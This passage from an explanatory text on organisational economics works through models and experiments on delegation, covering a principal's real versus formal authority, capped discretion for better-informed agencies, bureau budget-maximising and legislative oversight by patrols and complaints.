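| Cost doubles, manager's effort stays the same | 0.389 | 0.261 |
| Cost doubles, manager adjusts his effort | 0.469 | 0.315 |

If the manager's effort stayed the same, being busier would hurt the principal at either level of congruence. But because he expects her to interfere less, he searches harder. When *α* is 0.5, his effort rises from 0.667 to 0.857, and she is better off than before she became so busy. When *α* is 0.3, he also searches harder, but what he finds is worth too little to her to make up for the loss.

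The principal still has the right to make every decision. But with *α* at 0.5, the chance that she chooses the product line herself falls from 33 per cent to 14 per cent, and the chance that she approves the manager's choice rises from 44 per cent to 73 per cent.

In this example, overload helps the shopkeeper only when *α* is above about 0.41, and at that level of congruence she would do better to delegate outright. Overload is therefore most useful to a principal who would like to delegate but cannot. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that every boss is in this position, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. If they are right, the manager has little reason to trust the shopkeeper's promise to leave the choice to him on a day when she knows better.

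A manager who wants her subordinates to believe she will supervise them less can take on more subordinates, which leaves her less time for each. Aghion and Tirole note that she might prefer to announce that she will be playing golf, but no one would believe her, since she could always come back to the office.

They conclude that a firm should always give its managers a somewhat larger *span of control*, the number of subordinates one supervisor oversees, than seems sensible. Suppose one more subordinate would exactly pay for himself if everyone else worked as before. Hiring him also leaves the boss less attention for each of the others, who then show more initiative, so she should hire him and perhaps a few more. This advice assumes that the subordinates' job is to look for good projects, so it would not suit someone supervising cashiers.

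A boss is also more likely to approve what the agent proposes when the decision is urgent. If a product will soon be obsolete, she loses more by waiting to investigate than she gains. Splitting the profits among several owners can leave the agent with more real authority too, because each owner has less reason to investigate and hopes that another will.

A subordinate may deliberately withhold information from the boss. Suppose the manager has a tip that would make the shopkeeper's search easier. If she has formal authority, he gains from sharing it only if *β* is greater than *e*, that is, if her favourite is worth more to him than his own chance of finding something. In the example *β* is 0.5 and *e* is at least 0.588, so he keeps the tip to himself. If she had delegated, he would have no reason to hide it, because she could not use it against him.

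### Checking the till and checking the manager's judgement

The idea that less oversight can improve an agent's work seems to contradict the usual advice about theft. Aghion and Tirole explain the difference by comparing their model with monitoring models, in which everyone knows in advance what the wrong act is, such as a manager embezzling, a taxpayer cheating the tax authority or a borrower falsely claiming to be unable to pay. In those models, the agent behaves better when the principal checks more.

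No one knows which product line is right until someone investigates. When the shopkeeper investigates the lines herself, she competes with the manager to make the decision, so his work is less likely to affect the choice.

Most jobs contain both kinds of task. The shopkeeper can count the till every evening without discouraging her manager from studying the catalogues, provided he does not take it as an insult. She is more likely to discourage him if she reconsiders every order he places. A principal with only a few hours for supervision should therefore spend them first on checking for acts she can define in advance as wrong.

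### Decisions the principal can reverse

A principal can also let the agent act without approval and step in afterwards if the result is bad enough. Aghion and Tirole call this *contingent delegation*. It works best when stepping in is difficult, but not too difficult.

Suppose the manager can order stock without asking the shopkeeper, and she can cancel an order at a cost of $5,000. She will leave his order alone if she learns that another line would have earned $2,000 more, but cancel it if the other line would have earned $20,000 more. The manager knows that most of his choices will stand, so he still has good reason to investigate. Her power to cancel also limits how much she can lose when he orders the lines he favours.

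If cancelling were free, she would overrule him every time she knew of a better line, and he would have no more reason to look than if he needed her approval. If cancelling cost $50,000, she would never do it, and he would in effect have full authority. Contingent delegation falls between these two cases in both the initiative it encourages and the control the principal gives up.

Aghion and Tirole's examples include a president, who can act freely but may lose office through impeachment, and a board of directors, which may lose control of its company in a takeover. In both cases, stepping in is difficult, which protects the agent from interference over small matters.

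A boss with many subordinates may get the same result through her reputation. If she overrules one manager over a trivial choice, the rest will hear of it and stop trying. A patient boss may therefore let small mistakes pass even when she notices them. This makes sense only if she expects to need people's initiative again, so a boss who is about to retire has less reason to hold back.

### People keep more control than they should

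Real authority is hard to measure in a working organisation. Aghion and Tirole point out that counting how often managers overrule their subordinates would miss the proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. The most direct tests of the model are therefore laboratory experiments.

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned the model into a card game, played mostly by students in Zurich. Each pair of players, a principal and an agent, had to choose one of 36 cards. One lay face up and paid both players a small, safe amount. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent and the rest paid nothing. The principal first decided whether to hand the final choice to the agent. Both players could then pay for a better chance of seeing all the cards.

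Players used their authority much as the model predicts. Principals who kept the right to choose and saw the cards always picked their own favourite. Those who kept it but did not see the cards followed the agent's recommendation 94 per cent of the time.

Principals were much less willing to delegate than the model predicts. In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card paid the principal 35 points, almost as much as the 40 points from her own favourite, so she should always have delegated. Principals delegated only 36 per cent of the time in the first version and 43 per cent in the second. Those who did earned about 30 and 45 per cent more than those who kept control. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but Fehr and colleagues had also asked principals how much effort they expected from their agents. Given those expectations, delegating would have earned them more in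 68 per cent of the cases in which they kept control in the first version, and in 92 per cent in the second.

Inexperience explains little of this. In a 50-round game with an even larger reward for delegating, principals delegated only 57 per cent of the time in the second half. They seem to have disliked being overruled. After delegating, a principal who had seen the cards and watched the agent choose a different one was less likely to delegate in the next round than a principal who had seen nothing, although both received the same amount for the agent's card.

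Agents also reacted more strongly to a lack of authority than the model predicts. Between 30 and 50 per cent of players without the final choice made no effort at all, even though a little effort was nearly always worthwhile. Players with the final choice worked harder than they should have. A principal who keeps control may therefore reduce her agents' initiative more than Aghion and Tirole's equations imply.

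A second experiment, reported in *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes* (Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens, 2010), tested whether principals will stay ignorant on purpose. Managers could not hand over the final decision. A manager could only choose whether to pay 10 points to see everything her worker found out. If she didn't pay, she saw only the project he recommended. The worker knew her choice before deciding whether to spend 10 of his own points on investigating.

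When the manager and the worker had the same favourite project, monitoring was a waste of money. When their favourites differed slightly, monitoring was worthwhile, because the worker would still earn 80 points from the manager's favourite and so had reason to investigate. When their interests were further apart, he would earn only 15 points from her favourite, compared with an average of 65 from a project picked at random. If monitored, he would do better to find out nothing, so the manager would do better not to monitor him.

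Managers monitored 29 per cent of the time in the first case, 75 per cent in the second and 19 per cent in the third. Most saw that they should not monitor in the third case, where workers' interests differed most from their own, and monitoring there did sharply reduce workers' investigations. But when managers could not verify what a recommended project was worth, 53 per cent paid to monitor workers whose interests were identical to their own, which suggests that some people like to be in control even when they gain nothing from it.

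Both experiments used small stakes and strangers who met for an hour or two, so they provide little evidence of how large these effects are in a firm. But their results are a reason to doubt that organisations already delegate as much as they should.

### Where the model stops working

Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out performance pay. They assume either that the agent dislikes risk so much that bonuses do not motivate him, or that contracts cannot depend on the principal's profit. In both cases he earns a fixed wage, and the principal can motivate him only by letting him have his way more often.

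When the model includes bonuses, a larger one gives the agent more real authority. He searches harder because he shares in the profit, and the principal checks less because she keeps less of it. A large enough bonus removes the conflict. If the manager's private benefit is worth a tenth of the shopkeeper's profit, a bonus of slightly more than a tenth of the profit will lead him to recommend her favourite line. In the worked example, his benefit is as large as her profit, so a bonus large enough to remove the conflict would leave her with nothing.

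Aghion and Tirole see this pattern at General Electric in the 1980s. The corporate office gave its mature businesses little attention and controlled them through strict budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in newer businesses such as medical equipment, where good performance was harder to define. Bonuses can therefore replace some of a principal's attention, but only where she can measure what she wants.

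The model also assumes that the agent's favourite project is never bad for the principal. This is reasonable for a manager who prefers lines that are easy to stock, but much less so for one who might buy from his brother at inflated prices. If such an option is available and the manager knows about it from the start, delegating can even make him search less, because he already has an option he likes.

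Aghion and Tirole would have the principal forbid harmful options in advance, or keep a veto over them if no one can recognise them until later. Even if she knows nothing about the projects, she can refuse to approve one until the agent produces evidence that it is not harmful. The case for leaving an agent alone therefore applies only to the choices that remain after the principal has ruled out those that would seriously harm her.

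## How much discretion should a better-informed agent get?

A principal who rules out harmful choices in advance has to decide how strict to be. Bengt Holmström studied this problem in work published in 1984. Unlike the manager in Aghion and Tirole's model, Holmström's agent already knows the facts, so the principal only has to decide how much freedom to give him.

Political scientists use Holmström's approach to study how much discretion legislatures should give government agencies. They call their models *spatial* because each decision is a point on a line, and the distance between two people's favourite points measures how much they disagree.

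Suppose a legislature wants a rule on a chemical in drinking water. The strictness of the rule is a number, *d*. The legislature's ideal strictness is *t*, which depends on how harmful the chemical is. Economists call *t* the *state of the world*. The agency's chemists know *t*, while the legislators know only that it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The agency worries less than the legislature about the cost of treating water, so it always prefers a strictness of *t* + *b*, where *b* is its *bias*.

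The legislature's loss is (*d* − *t*)² and the agency's is (*d* − *t* − *b*)², so doubling an error quadruples the loss. If the legislature decides alone, its best guess is 1/2, and its average loss is the variance of *t*, 1/12 or about 0.083. If it delegates fully, every rule is too strict by *b* and it loses *b*². With a bias of 0.2, this is 0.040, less than half the loss from deciding alone.

Full delegation is better than deciding alone when *b*² < 1/12, which means *b* is below about 0.289.

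### Setting a cap

The legislature can do better still by letting the agency choose any rule up to a maximum strictness. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) report in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that the best maximum in Holmström's model is 1 − *b*.

To see why, call the cap *c*. The agency chooses its favourite rule when that is below *c*, and otherwise chooses *c* itself. It therefore hits the cap whenever *t* is above *c* − *b*. In those cases the legislature is in effect setting the rule, knowing only that *t* lies between *c* − *b* and 1. Its best choice is the midpoint, so

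*c* = (1 + *c* − *b*)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*

When *b* is 0.2, the cap is 0.8. The agency chooses its favourite rule if *t* is below 0.6 and 0.8 otherwise. The legislature needs no minimum, because the agency never wants a rule that is too lenient.

In general, the agency gets its favourite rule with probability 1 − 2*b*, and the legislature then loses *b*². In the remaining cases the rule is 1 − *b* and *t* is spread evenly over a distance *b* on either side of it, which adds 2*b*³/3 to the average loss. The total is

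(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

With a bias of 0.2, the loss under capped delegation is 0.029, compared with 0.040 under full delegation. Capped delegation remains better than deciding alone until *b* reaches 0.5, when the cap is also 0.5. The agency never wants anything below that cap, so it has no discretion left.

The calculation assumes that the agency obeys the cap. Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* models a bureaucrat who can violate the legislature's limits but suffers some loss by doing so. If that loss is small, the agency may still set a rule of 0.9 under a cap of 0.8.

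### Asking for advice instead

The legislature could also keep the decision and ask the agency how harmful the chemical is. If the legislators believed the report, an agency with a bias of 0.2 would report *t* + 0.2 and get the rule it wanted. Legislators who expected this would subtract 0.2, so the agency would add 0.4, and so on. The legislators therefore cannot trust any exact report.

A legislature can trust a vague report from a biased agency. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a biased expert can credibly report which of a few ranges the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.2, the agency can credibly report whether *t* is below or above 0.1. The legislature then chooses the midpoint of that range, 0.05 or 0.55. If *t* is exactly 0.1, the agency's favourite rule is 0.3, halfway between the two, so it likes them equally. It prefers 0.05 if *t* is lower and 0.55 if *t* is higher,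 so it has no reason to lie.

Such advice is not very useful, because "above 0.1" covers nine-tenths of the possibilities. The legislature's average loss is 0.061. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the agency cannot credibly communicate anything.

| Agency's bias (*b*) | Decide alone | Ask for advice | Delegate fully | Delegate with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | **0.0023** |
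| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | **0.0087** |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | **0.0293** |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | **0.0540** |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | **0.0747** |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Wouter Dessein compared advice with full delegation in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) and found that the principal does better to delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. In the drinking-water example, full delegation is better for the legislature whenever advice carries any information. When the agency's advice can distinguish two ranges, the legislature's loss is *b*² + 1/48 with advice and *b*² with full delegation. With a bias of 0.05, advice can distinguish three ranges, but the loss is still over six times as large as with full delegation.

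Dessein also found that a principal who delegates usually does worse if she keeps a veto, unless the conflict is extreme. This is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's advice to keep a veto over harmful options, because an agent with a small, known bias will not propose anything disastrous, so a veto would prevent little. Sometimes the principal does best by handing the decision to an intermediary.

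Dessein's comparison assumes a decision with many possible levels, such as how strict a rule should be. In *Accept or Reject*, the principal can only approve or refuse a project. If she has no information of her own, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome, because she follows the agent's recommendation.

### When the agent can pay for authority

The models discussed so far include no payments between the principal and the agent. In *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, Foerster and Habermacher (2025) let the agent charge a fee for its services or pay the principal for the right to decide. They have multinational companies in mind, where a subsidiary knows its local market and headquarters controls the budget.

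Suppose a subsidiary has a bias of 0.4. Headquarters would lose 0.160 under full delegation, compared with 0.083 if it decided alone, so it would refuse to delegate without a payment. But the subsidiary loses 0.243 when headquarters decides alone and nothing when it decides for itself. If both sides care equally about the decision, the subsidiary can pay headquarters 0.077 to make up the difference and still be better off. It would be willing to pay this even if it cared only about a third as much as headquarters.

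When the two sides have similar aims, the payment goes the other way, because headquarters gains from using the subsidiary's knowledge and will pay a fee for it. In either case, they settle on the arrangement with the highest combined payoff.

The agent may also offer to limit its own discretion. If the two sides care equally and can agree on a cap as well as a payment, they choose a cap of 1. With a bias of 0.4, headquarters acting only in its own interest would set the cap at 0.6, and without a cap the subsidiary would sometimes go as high as 1.4.

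Payments therefore make delegation more common and increase the agent's discretion if the agent cares enough about the decision. This is efficient for the two parties, but it doesn't account for the effects on everyone else. The result also has limited use in government, where an agency usually cannot pay the legislature for more discretion.

### Choosing an ally

The *ally principle* has two versions: a principal should choose the agent whose aims are closest to her own, and she should give a closer agent more discretion. Both are true in Holmström's model. As the bias rises from 0 to 0.5, the legislature's loss under the best cap increases and the cap falls.

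The principle holds only if the agents are alike in every other way. Suppose the legislature can choose between an expert agency with a bias of 0.2 and a loyal agency that has no bias but learns *t* only half the time and otherwise knows as little as the legislators. The legislature's expected loss is half of 1/12, or 0.042, with the loyal agency and 0.029 with the expert agency under a cap. The loyal agency would have to learn *t* about 65 per cent of the time to be the better choice.

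Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined which assumptions the standard results depend on. According to Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, they found that the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed, but can fail when they are not or when some agents are more capable than others. Bendor and Meirowitz also found that surprisingly few results depend on the principal's dislike of risk, while many more depend on the assumption that every policy is equally uncertain. In the drinking-water example, that assumption would mean the legislators can predict the effects of an untried treatment as well as those of the current one.

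Jo shows that the ally principle can also fail inside a hierarchy. Suppose the legislature wants a policy of 0.5, the civil servants want 0.9, and the head of the agency will overturn their work only if it is more than 0.2 away from what the head wants. If the legislature appoints a head who wants 0.5, the civil servants can set the policy at 0.7. If it appoints one who wants 0.3, the highest they can set it is 0.5, so the legislature does better with a head who disagrees with it in the opposite direction from the staff.

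Anesi and Seidmann found further exceptions by assuming that the state of the world can take only a few values. Suppose *t* must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, all equally likely, and the agency's bias is 0.4. The legislature's best menu for an expert agency has three options: 0.20, 0.60 and 0.87. It omits the values in between because the agency would choose them too often. If the bias rises to 0.42, the menu becomes 0.21, 0.63 and 0.88. The legislature still prefers the less biased agency, but it gives the more biased one just as many options and makes each stricter.

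They also found that the legislature may prefer an agency that knows less. With a bias of 0.4, an expert agency leaves the legislature with an average loss of 0.042. An amateur agency with the same bias cannot distinguish 0 from 1/3, and the legislature can offer it just two options, 0.27 and 0.87. The amateur chooses 0.27 in both of the low cases, and the average loss falls to 0.033. An expert offered the same menu would choose 0.87 on learning that *t* was 1/3, because its favourite rule would then be 0.73.

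This works only if the amateur is ignorant of the right things. An agency that simply knows the facts less often is never better than an expert with the same bias. So Anesi and Seidmann's result is a weak reason to appoint someone unqualified, but it does show that choosing poorly informed political appointees is not necessarily a sacrifice the principal makes for loyalty.

### Giving more discretion when less is known

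According to the *uncertainty principle*, a principal should delegate more when she knows less about the state of the world. If she delegates fully, she loses *b*² however uncertain she is, while her loss from deciding alone grows with her uncertainty.

Suppose *t* could lie anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5, instead of between 0 and 1. The legislature's loss from deciding alone rises from 0.083 to 0.333. For an agency with a bias of 0.2, the best cap rises from 0.8 to 1.3, and the loss from capped delegation rises only from 0.029 to 0.035. The legislature is worse off, but it gains much more from delegating.

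Uncertainty is a reason to delegate only if the agent knows something the principal does not. If a new chemical puzzles the agency's chemists as much as it puzzles the legislators, uncertainty is no reason to delegate to the chemists. The effect of uncertainty also depends on the shape of the losses. Anesi and Seidmann note that Holmström proved that more uncertainty leads to more discretion when losses are quadratic, and that the result may not hold for other losses.

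They add that the principle can fail when there are only a few possible states. For example, suppose *t* is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the agency's bias is 0.4. The legislature can allow only the rules 0 and 1, and the agency will choose the right one every time. Now suppose *t* may be 0.15 higher or lower than either value. When *t* is 0.15, the agency's favourite rule is 0.55, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so it would choose the wrong rule from that menu. The gain from delegating falls from 0.25 to 0.2475, although the legislature is now more uncertain.

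### Discretion as a reward for expertise

All these calculations take the agent's expertise as given. Officials have to acquire it, and much of what they learn, such as how an agency keeps its records, is of little use in any other job. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) ask why anyone would make that effort when the private sector pays better and the government does not pay extra for expertise.

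In their model, slackers learn nothing and leave as soon as they can, because they care only about pay. A zealot may stay if the legislature lets her influence policy. Suppose becoming an expert would cost her the equivalent of $40,000. Using her expertise in her first few years is worth $25,000 to her. Staying on with more discretion is worth another $30,000, but she would have to give up $10,000 in pay. If her job is secure, expertise is worth $45,000 to her, more than the $40,000 it costs, so she learns. If she has only a 50 per cent chance of keeping the job, its expected value falls to $35,000, so she does not learn.

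The job security that critics of the civil service complain about may therefore help produce expertise. But security alone would not be enough, because a civil servant also needs the prospect of discretion.

Once an official is an expert, the legislature wants to give her discretion in order to use what she knows, so it does not have to make any special promise. It gives no discretion to an official it knows is uninformed, because she would only use it to push policy towards her own views. It gives new officials an intermediate amount, because only some of them will become experts.

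Either the legislature gives no discretion and officials act as short-term clerks, or it gives discretion and zealots become experts who shift policy toward their own preferences. Gailmard and Patty conclude that it cannot have "neutral competence", meaning experts who faithfully carry out whatever the legislature wants. To get expertise, the legislature must accept some policy drift, which may not be worthwhile when a policy involves little uncertainty or when officials' aims are very different from the legislature's.

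Their argument further complicates the ally principle. A zealot with extreme views uses her discretion to move policy further from what the legislature wants, but she has more reason to become an expert and stay, because she dislikes what would happen to policy without her. She has less reason to stay when many other officials share her commitment, since each can leave the work to someone else.

However, giving an expert authority may encourage him to learn the wrong things. In Deimen and Szalay (2016), *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert chooses how much to learn about the principal's interests and how much about his own. He learns about both if he has to persuade the principal, but only about his own if he has the final say. This problem doesn't arise in Gailmard and Patty's model because their zealot has only one kind of expertise to acquire.

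### Do legislatures behave this way?

Researchers have tested the ally principle by looking at the laws that legislatures pass. They rarely have a good measure of what the people running an agency want, so they usually compare periods of unified and divided government. When one party controls both the legislature and the executive, those people probably share more of the legislature's aims, so the principle predicts that the legislature will delegate more.

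In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied delegation by the US Congress, using the summaries of important laws that *Congressional Quarterly* had published since the Second World War. Jo reports that they found Congress delegated less under divided government, and that members were less likely to vote for delegation when the president belonged to the other party.

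In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan examined the wording of American state laws from 1995 and 1996 on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They treated more detailed laws as leaving agencies less discretion, and concluded that unified governments delegate more. Jo considers this result unclear because it depends on the sum of two statistical estimates, and Huber and Shipan did not report enough information to judge how precise that sum is.

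Craig Volden's 2002 study of a cash welfare programme, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, covered state laws from 1935 to 1996. He found no link between divided government and the powers that legislatures gave to agencies. However, Anesi and Seidmann cite his study as strong support for the uncertainty principle.

The evidence for the ally principle is therefore mixed, and the measures are weak. Divided government is only a rough guide to how far an agency's aims differ from the legislature's, especially if career staff shape policy as much as the politicians who lead them. The detail in a law is also an imperfect measure of discretion, because a long law may grant many powers rather than impose many restrictions, and the legislature may keep control under a short law through oversight procedures. Studies of legal texts cannot show whether agencies stay within their limits.

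### Measuring discretion in the laboratory

In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) ran an experiment with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. They set the conflict of interest between a manager and a worker and counted the options the manager allowed. The pair had to choose among three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, the manager preferred project A and the worker preferred C, with B as a compromise.

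The chance of conflict was 25, 40 or 60 per cent. If workers are selfish, the manager should allow all three projects at 25 per cent, only A and B at 40 per cent, and only A at 60 per cent. The table shows what managers did when they had to delegate.

| Chance of conflict | Allowed all three projects | Allowed two | Allowed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 40% | 14% | 64% | 23% |
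| 60% | 13% | 45% | 42% |

Managers gave less discretion when conflict was more likely, as the ally principle predicts. When conflict was most likely, 58 per cent of them still left the worker some choice, which was more than they should have allowed.

When managers could choose between delegating and asking for advice, their choice did not vary consistently with the chance of conflict. Many kept the decision and asked for advice. This was more reasonable than Dessein's result suggests, because Dessein assumes that the principal knows how biased the agent is, and these managers did not know whether there was a conflict. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests coincided with the manager's, and distorted their reports mainly when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may be enough to sustain this pattern, because they give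 even selfish workers a reason to keep their reports informative.

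## What do government bureaus divert, and how do legislatures hold them to their mandate?

The drinking-water agency wanted stricter rules than the legislature did, but its work cost nothing. Real agencies need money, and they usually know much better than the legislature how much their work costs. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), by the economist William Niskanen, set out the best-known model of how an agency might use this advantage. Niskanen developed the model in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*.

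Niskanen defined a *bureau* as an organisation that promises a certain output in return for a total budget, instead of selling each unit at a price. He assumed that its head wants the largest possible budget, because salary, power, reputation and perks all tend to grow with it. He thought officials who care little about making money want this too, since anyone who wants to change things in the public interest needs funds to do it.

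### An all-or-nothing offer

Suppose a state's road bureau resurfaces roads, starting with the worst. After it has done *q* miles, one more mile is worth 100 − *q* to the legislature and costs 60, both in thousands of dollars. The efficient amount is 40 miles, where another mile is worth what it costs. Those 40 miles are worth 3,200 in total and cost 2,400, so the legislature could gain 800.

Niskanen's bureau does not let the legislature order 40 miles. Only the bureau knows the true cost, and it offers a whole programme for a whole budget, take it or leave it. The legislature will accept anything at least as good as having no roads resurfaced, so the bureau can ask for the full value of the programme, 100*q* − *q*²/2. It also has to deliver what it promised, so the budget must cover its costs of 60*q*. The largest budget that meets both conditions is where

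100*q* − *q*²/2 = 60*q*, which gives *q* = 80

The bureau resurfaces 80 miles, twice the efficient amount, for 4,800. The last mile is worth 20 and costs 60. The second 40 miles cost 2,400 and are worth only 1,600. This loss of 800 cancels the gain on the first 40, so the legislature is no better off than if it had no road bureau.

No one in this example steals or shirks. An auditor checking the accounts would find that every mile cost 60, the lowest possible amount. To find the problem, someone would have to ask whether the last 40 miles were worth resurfacing.

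If each mile instead costs only 40, the bureau stops at 100 miles, because further miles are worth nothing and would not raise its budget. It receives 5,000 but needs only 4,000. Niskanen called the difference "fat", and argued that a bureau in this position has no reason even to find out its lowest possible cost. He used the two cases to explain why bureaus seem both to look for savings and to waste huge sums. A new bureau with a tight budget can use savings to expand, while an older one facing fast-growing demand gains nothing from them.

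Niskanen also expected a bureau's suppliers to campaign for it. In his numerical example, where buying more inputs raises their price, a bureau produces about two-thirds more than a competitive industry would, and its suppliers gain nearly three times as much.

### Keeping the money instead

A head who wants comfort rather than a large programme would use the same advantage differently. The economist David Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* compares two officials, Abe and Bernie. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for the tax authority. Most people would rather be Bernie, who has $1 million and no duties.

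Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had modelled this idea in 1974. Officials in their model value *slack*, the difference between the budget and the lowest cost of the promised output. The table shows how much slack the road bureau can get from programmes of different sizes when each mile costs 60.

| Miles | Most the legislature would pay | Lowest cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 |
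| 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | **800** |
| 60 | 4,200 | 3,600 | 600 |
| 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 |

A bureau that cares only about slack resurfaces 40 miles, the efficient amount. It takes 3,200 for work that costs 2,400 and keeps the other 800 as slack, perhaps spending it on extra staff and conferences. An official who values both slack and a large programme will choose something in between, such as 60 miles with 600 of slack.

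The legislature loses the same 800 whether the bureau takes it as slack or spends it on unnecessary roads. But a cost audit can find slack, and the staff enjoy some of what they spend on themselves. The unnecessary roads are worth less than they cost, and the spending on them looks proper in the accounts.

Slack may be easiest to see at the end of the financial year, when most American agencies have to return unspent money. *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée, 2013) cites a 2005 audit by the US Defense Department's inspector general, which found that 74 of the 75 purchases examined from the end of the 2004 financial year were hastily planned or improperly funded. The department had also "parked" $2 billion of unspent money in an account meant for information technology, apparently to keep it out of Congress's sight. A rush to spend does not prove that the original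 budget was too large, because a careful manager who holds back money for emergencies will have some left in a quiet year, but it is harder to excuse hiding the money from Congress.

### Do officials want larger budgets?

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials have little reason to fight for a bigger budget. They do the lobbying and then have more people to manage and more that can go wrong, while much of the benefit goes to others in the department. In his *bureau-shaping* model, they would rather work on interesting problems in a small, elite office close to ministers. They may therefore be happy to hand routine work to contractors or separate agencies, even though this shrinks their own department. The model fits the British reforms that began in 1988, which moved much of the government's routine work into executive agencies and left small policy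 departments at the centre.

Niskanen's defenders can reply that a bureau-shaping official still knows more than the legislature about what the work costs, and may use that knowledge to protect the interesting jobs and get rid of the dull ones, whatever the public needs. Dunleavy's objection therefore damages the prediction of 80 miles of road much more than the idea that officials divert resources. Niskanen himself moved in this direction by giving officials more complicated motives in a revised model published in 1975, as Miller and Moe (1983) note in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*.

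The evidence that officials maximise budgets is weak. Khalil and colleagues cite research finding that an American official's salary does not depend on the agency's budget, and that agency heads may argue for increases but have little control over what they get. High costs per unit are evidence of slack rather than budget maximising, which limits the support the model gets from 1970s studies, cited by its supporters, in which public bureaus provided services less efficiently than private firms. A budget-maximising bureau that resurfaced 80 miles at the lowest possible cost would look efficient in such a study.

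Niskanen admitted that his theory was difficult to test. He suggested comparing public and private hospitals or rubbish collectors, but competition from private hospitals may be what makes a public hospital behave well. There is also no private firm that does the work of the Defense Department, where he thought a test mattered most.

### Why would a legislature accept the offer?

Miller and Moe's main objection is that the legislature in Niskanen's model behaves irrationally. It tells the bureau the most it would pay for every possible programme and then lets the bureau choose. Real legislatures set the budget themselves, and they can investigate costs by sending in auditors, asking outside experts or looking at what neighbouring states pay. In the road example, learning the true cost would be worth up to 800.

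To gain from knowing the cost, a legislature must also decide the size of the programme. If it knows that each mile costs 60 but can only choose between 80 miles and none, it gains nothing.

Miller and Moe therefore let a legislative committee pay a flat price per mile and choose how many miles to buy. If the road bureau says a mile costs 70, the committee buys 30 miles and the bureau gets 2,100. If it truthfully says 60, the committee buys 40 miles and the bureau gets 2,400. A bureau that wants the largest budget will tell the truth, and the legislature keeps the whole gain of 800. John Conybeare points out in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can charge the legislature the full value of each unit separately, which economists call perfect price discrimination.

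A bureau asked for a flat price may still overstate its costs. If a mile costs 40, the bureau does better to say 50. The committee then buys 50 miles for 2,500, whereas at a price of 40 it would have bought 60 miles for 2,400. The bureau gets 500 of slack and the state gets ten miles too few, whereas Niskanen predicted too many. Miller and Moe's remedy is for the committee to conceal how much it wants and make the bureau say first how many miles it would supply at each price. A budget-maximising bureau that cannot predict the committee's choice does best to promise as many miles as each price will cover, which reveals its costs. This would probably work less well if the committee had bought roads from the same bureau for twenty years, because the bureau could guess what the committee would pay.

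Niskanen answered the charge of irrationality by arguing that committee members usually want more of a bureau's services than the rest of the legislature does, and that the committee presents the full chamber with a single budget to accept or reject. Miller and Moe replied that, if so, much of the blame for oversized government belongs to the way the legislature organises itself. They also pointed to research describing the committees that set budgets as frugal.

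### Inspections and complaints

To control its agencies, a legislature has to find out what they are doing, but its members have little time. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of doing this. In *police-patrol* oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to find violations and deter others. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still uses the distinction, and gives annual budget hearings as an example of police-patrol oversight.

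Complaints can save a legislative committee a great deal of time. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, 20 of which break the law, and the committee's staff have time to investigate 20. If they choose at random, they will find an average of 0.4 violations a year. Now suppose people complain about 15 of the unlawful decisions and 15 of the lawful ones. If the staff investigate 20 of these 30 complaints, they will find about ten violations a year.

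The chance of catching a particular violation rises from 2 per cent to an average of 50 per cent. For the shop manager, the same change would cut the job rent needed to deter theft from 49 times the amount at stake to the amount itself.

Relying on complaints also suits politicians. McCubbins points out that a member of Congress who responds to a complaint can claim credit for fixing something constituents care about, whereas a problem found on patrol may matter to no voter.

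Under this system, five of the 20 violations bring no complaint, so the agency can commit them safely. These probably harm people who are poorly organised or do not know what has happened. A random patrol gives everyone the same small protection. Complaints may also come too late. The Congressional Research Service gives the 2014 scandal over long waits at veterans' hospitals as an example of a fire alarm. Congress held investigations and passed a law after CNN and the department's inspector general reported on the problem, but some veterans had already died while waiting for care.

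Legislators also have to respond to complaints, because an agency has little reason to fear complaints it expects Congress to ignore. Hall and Miler (2008) stress that procedures reduce the need for legislators to intervene in agency decisions but do not remove it.

### Rules about how to decide

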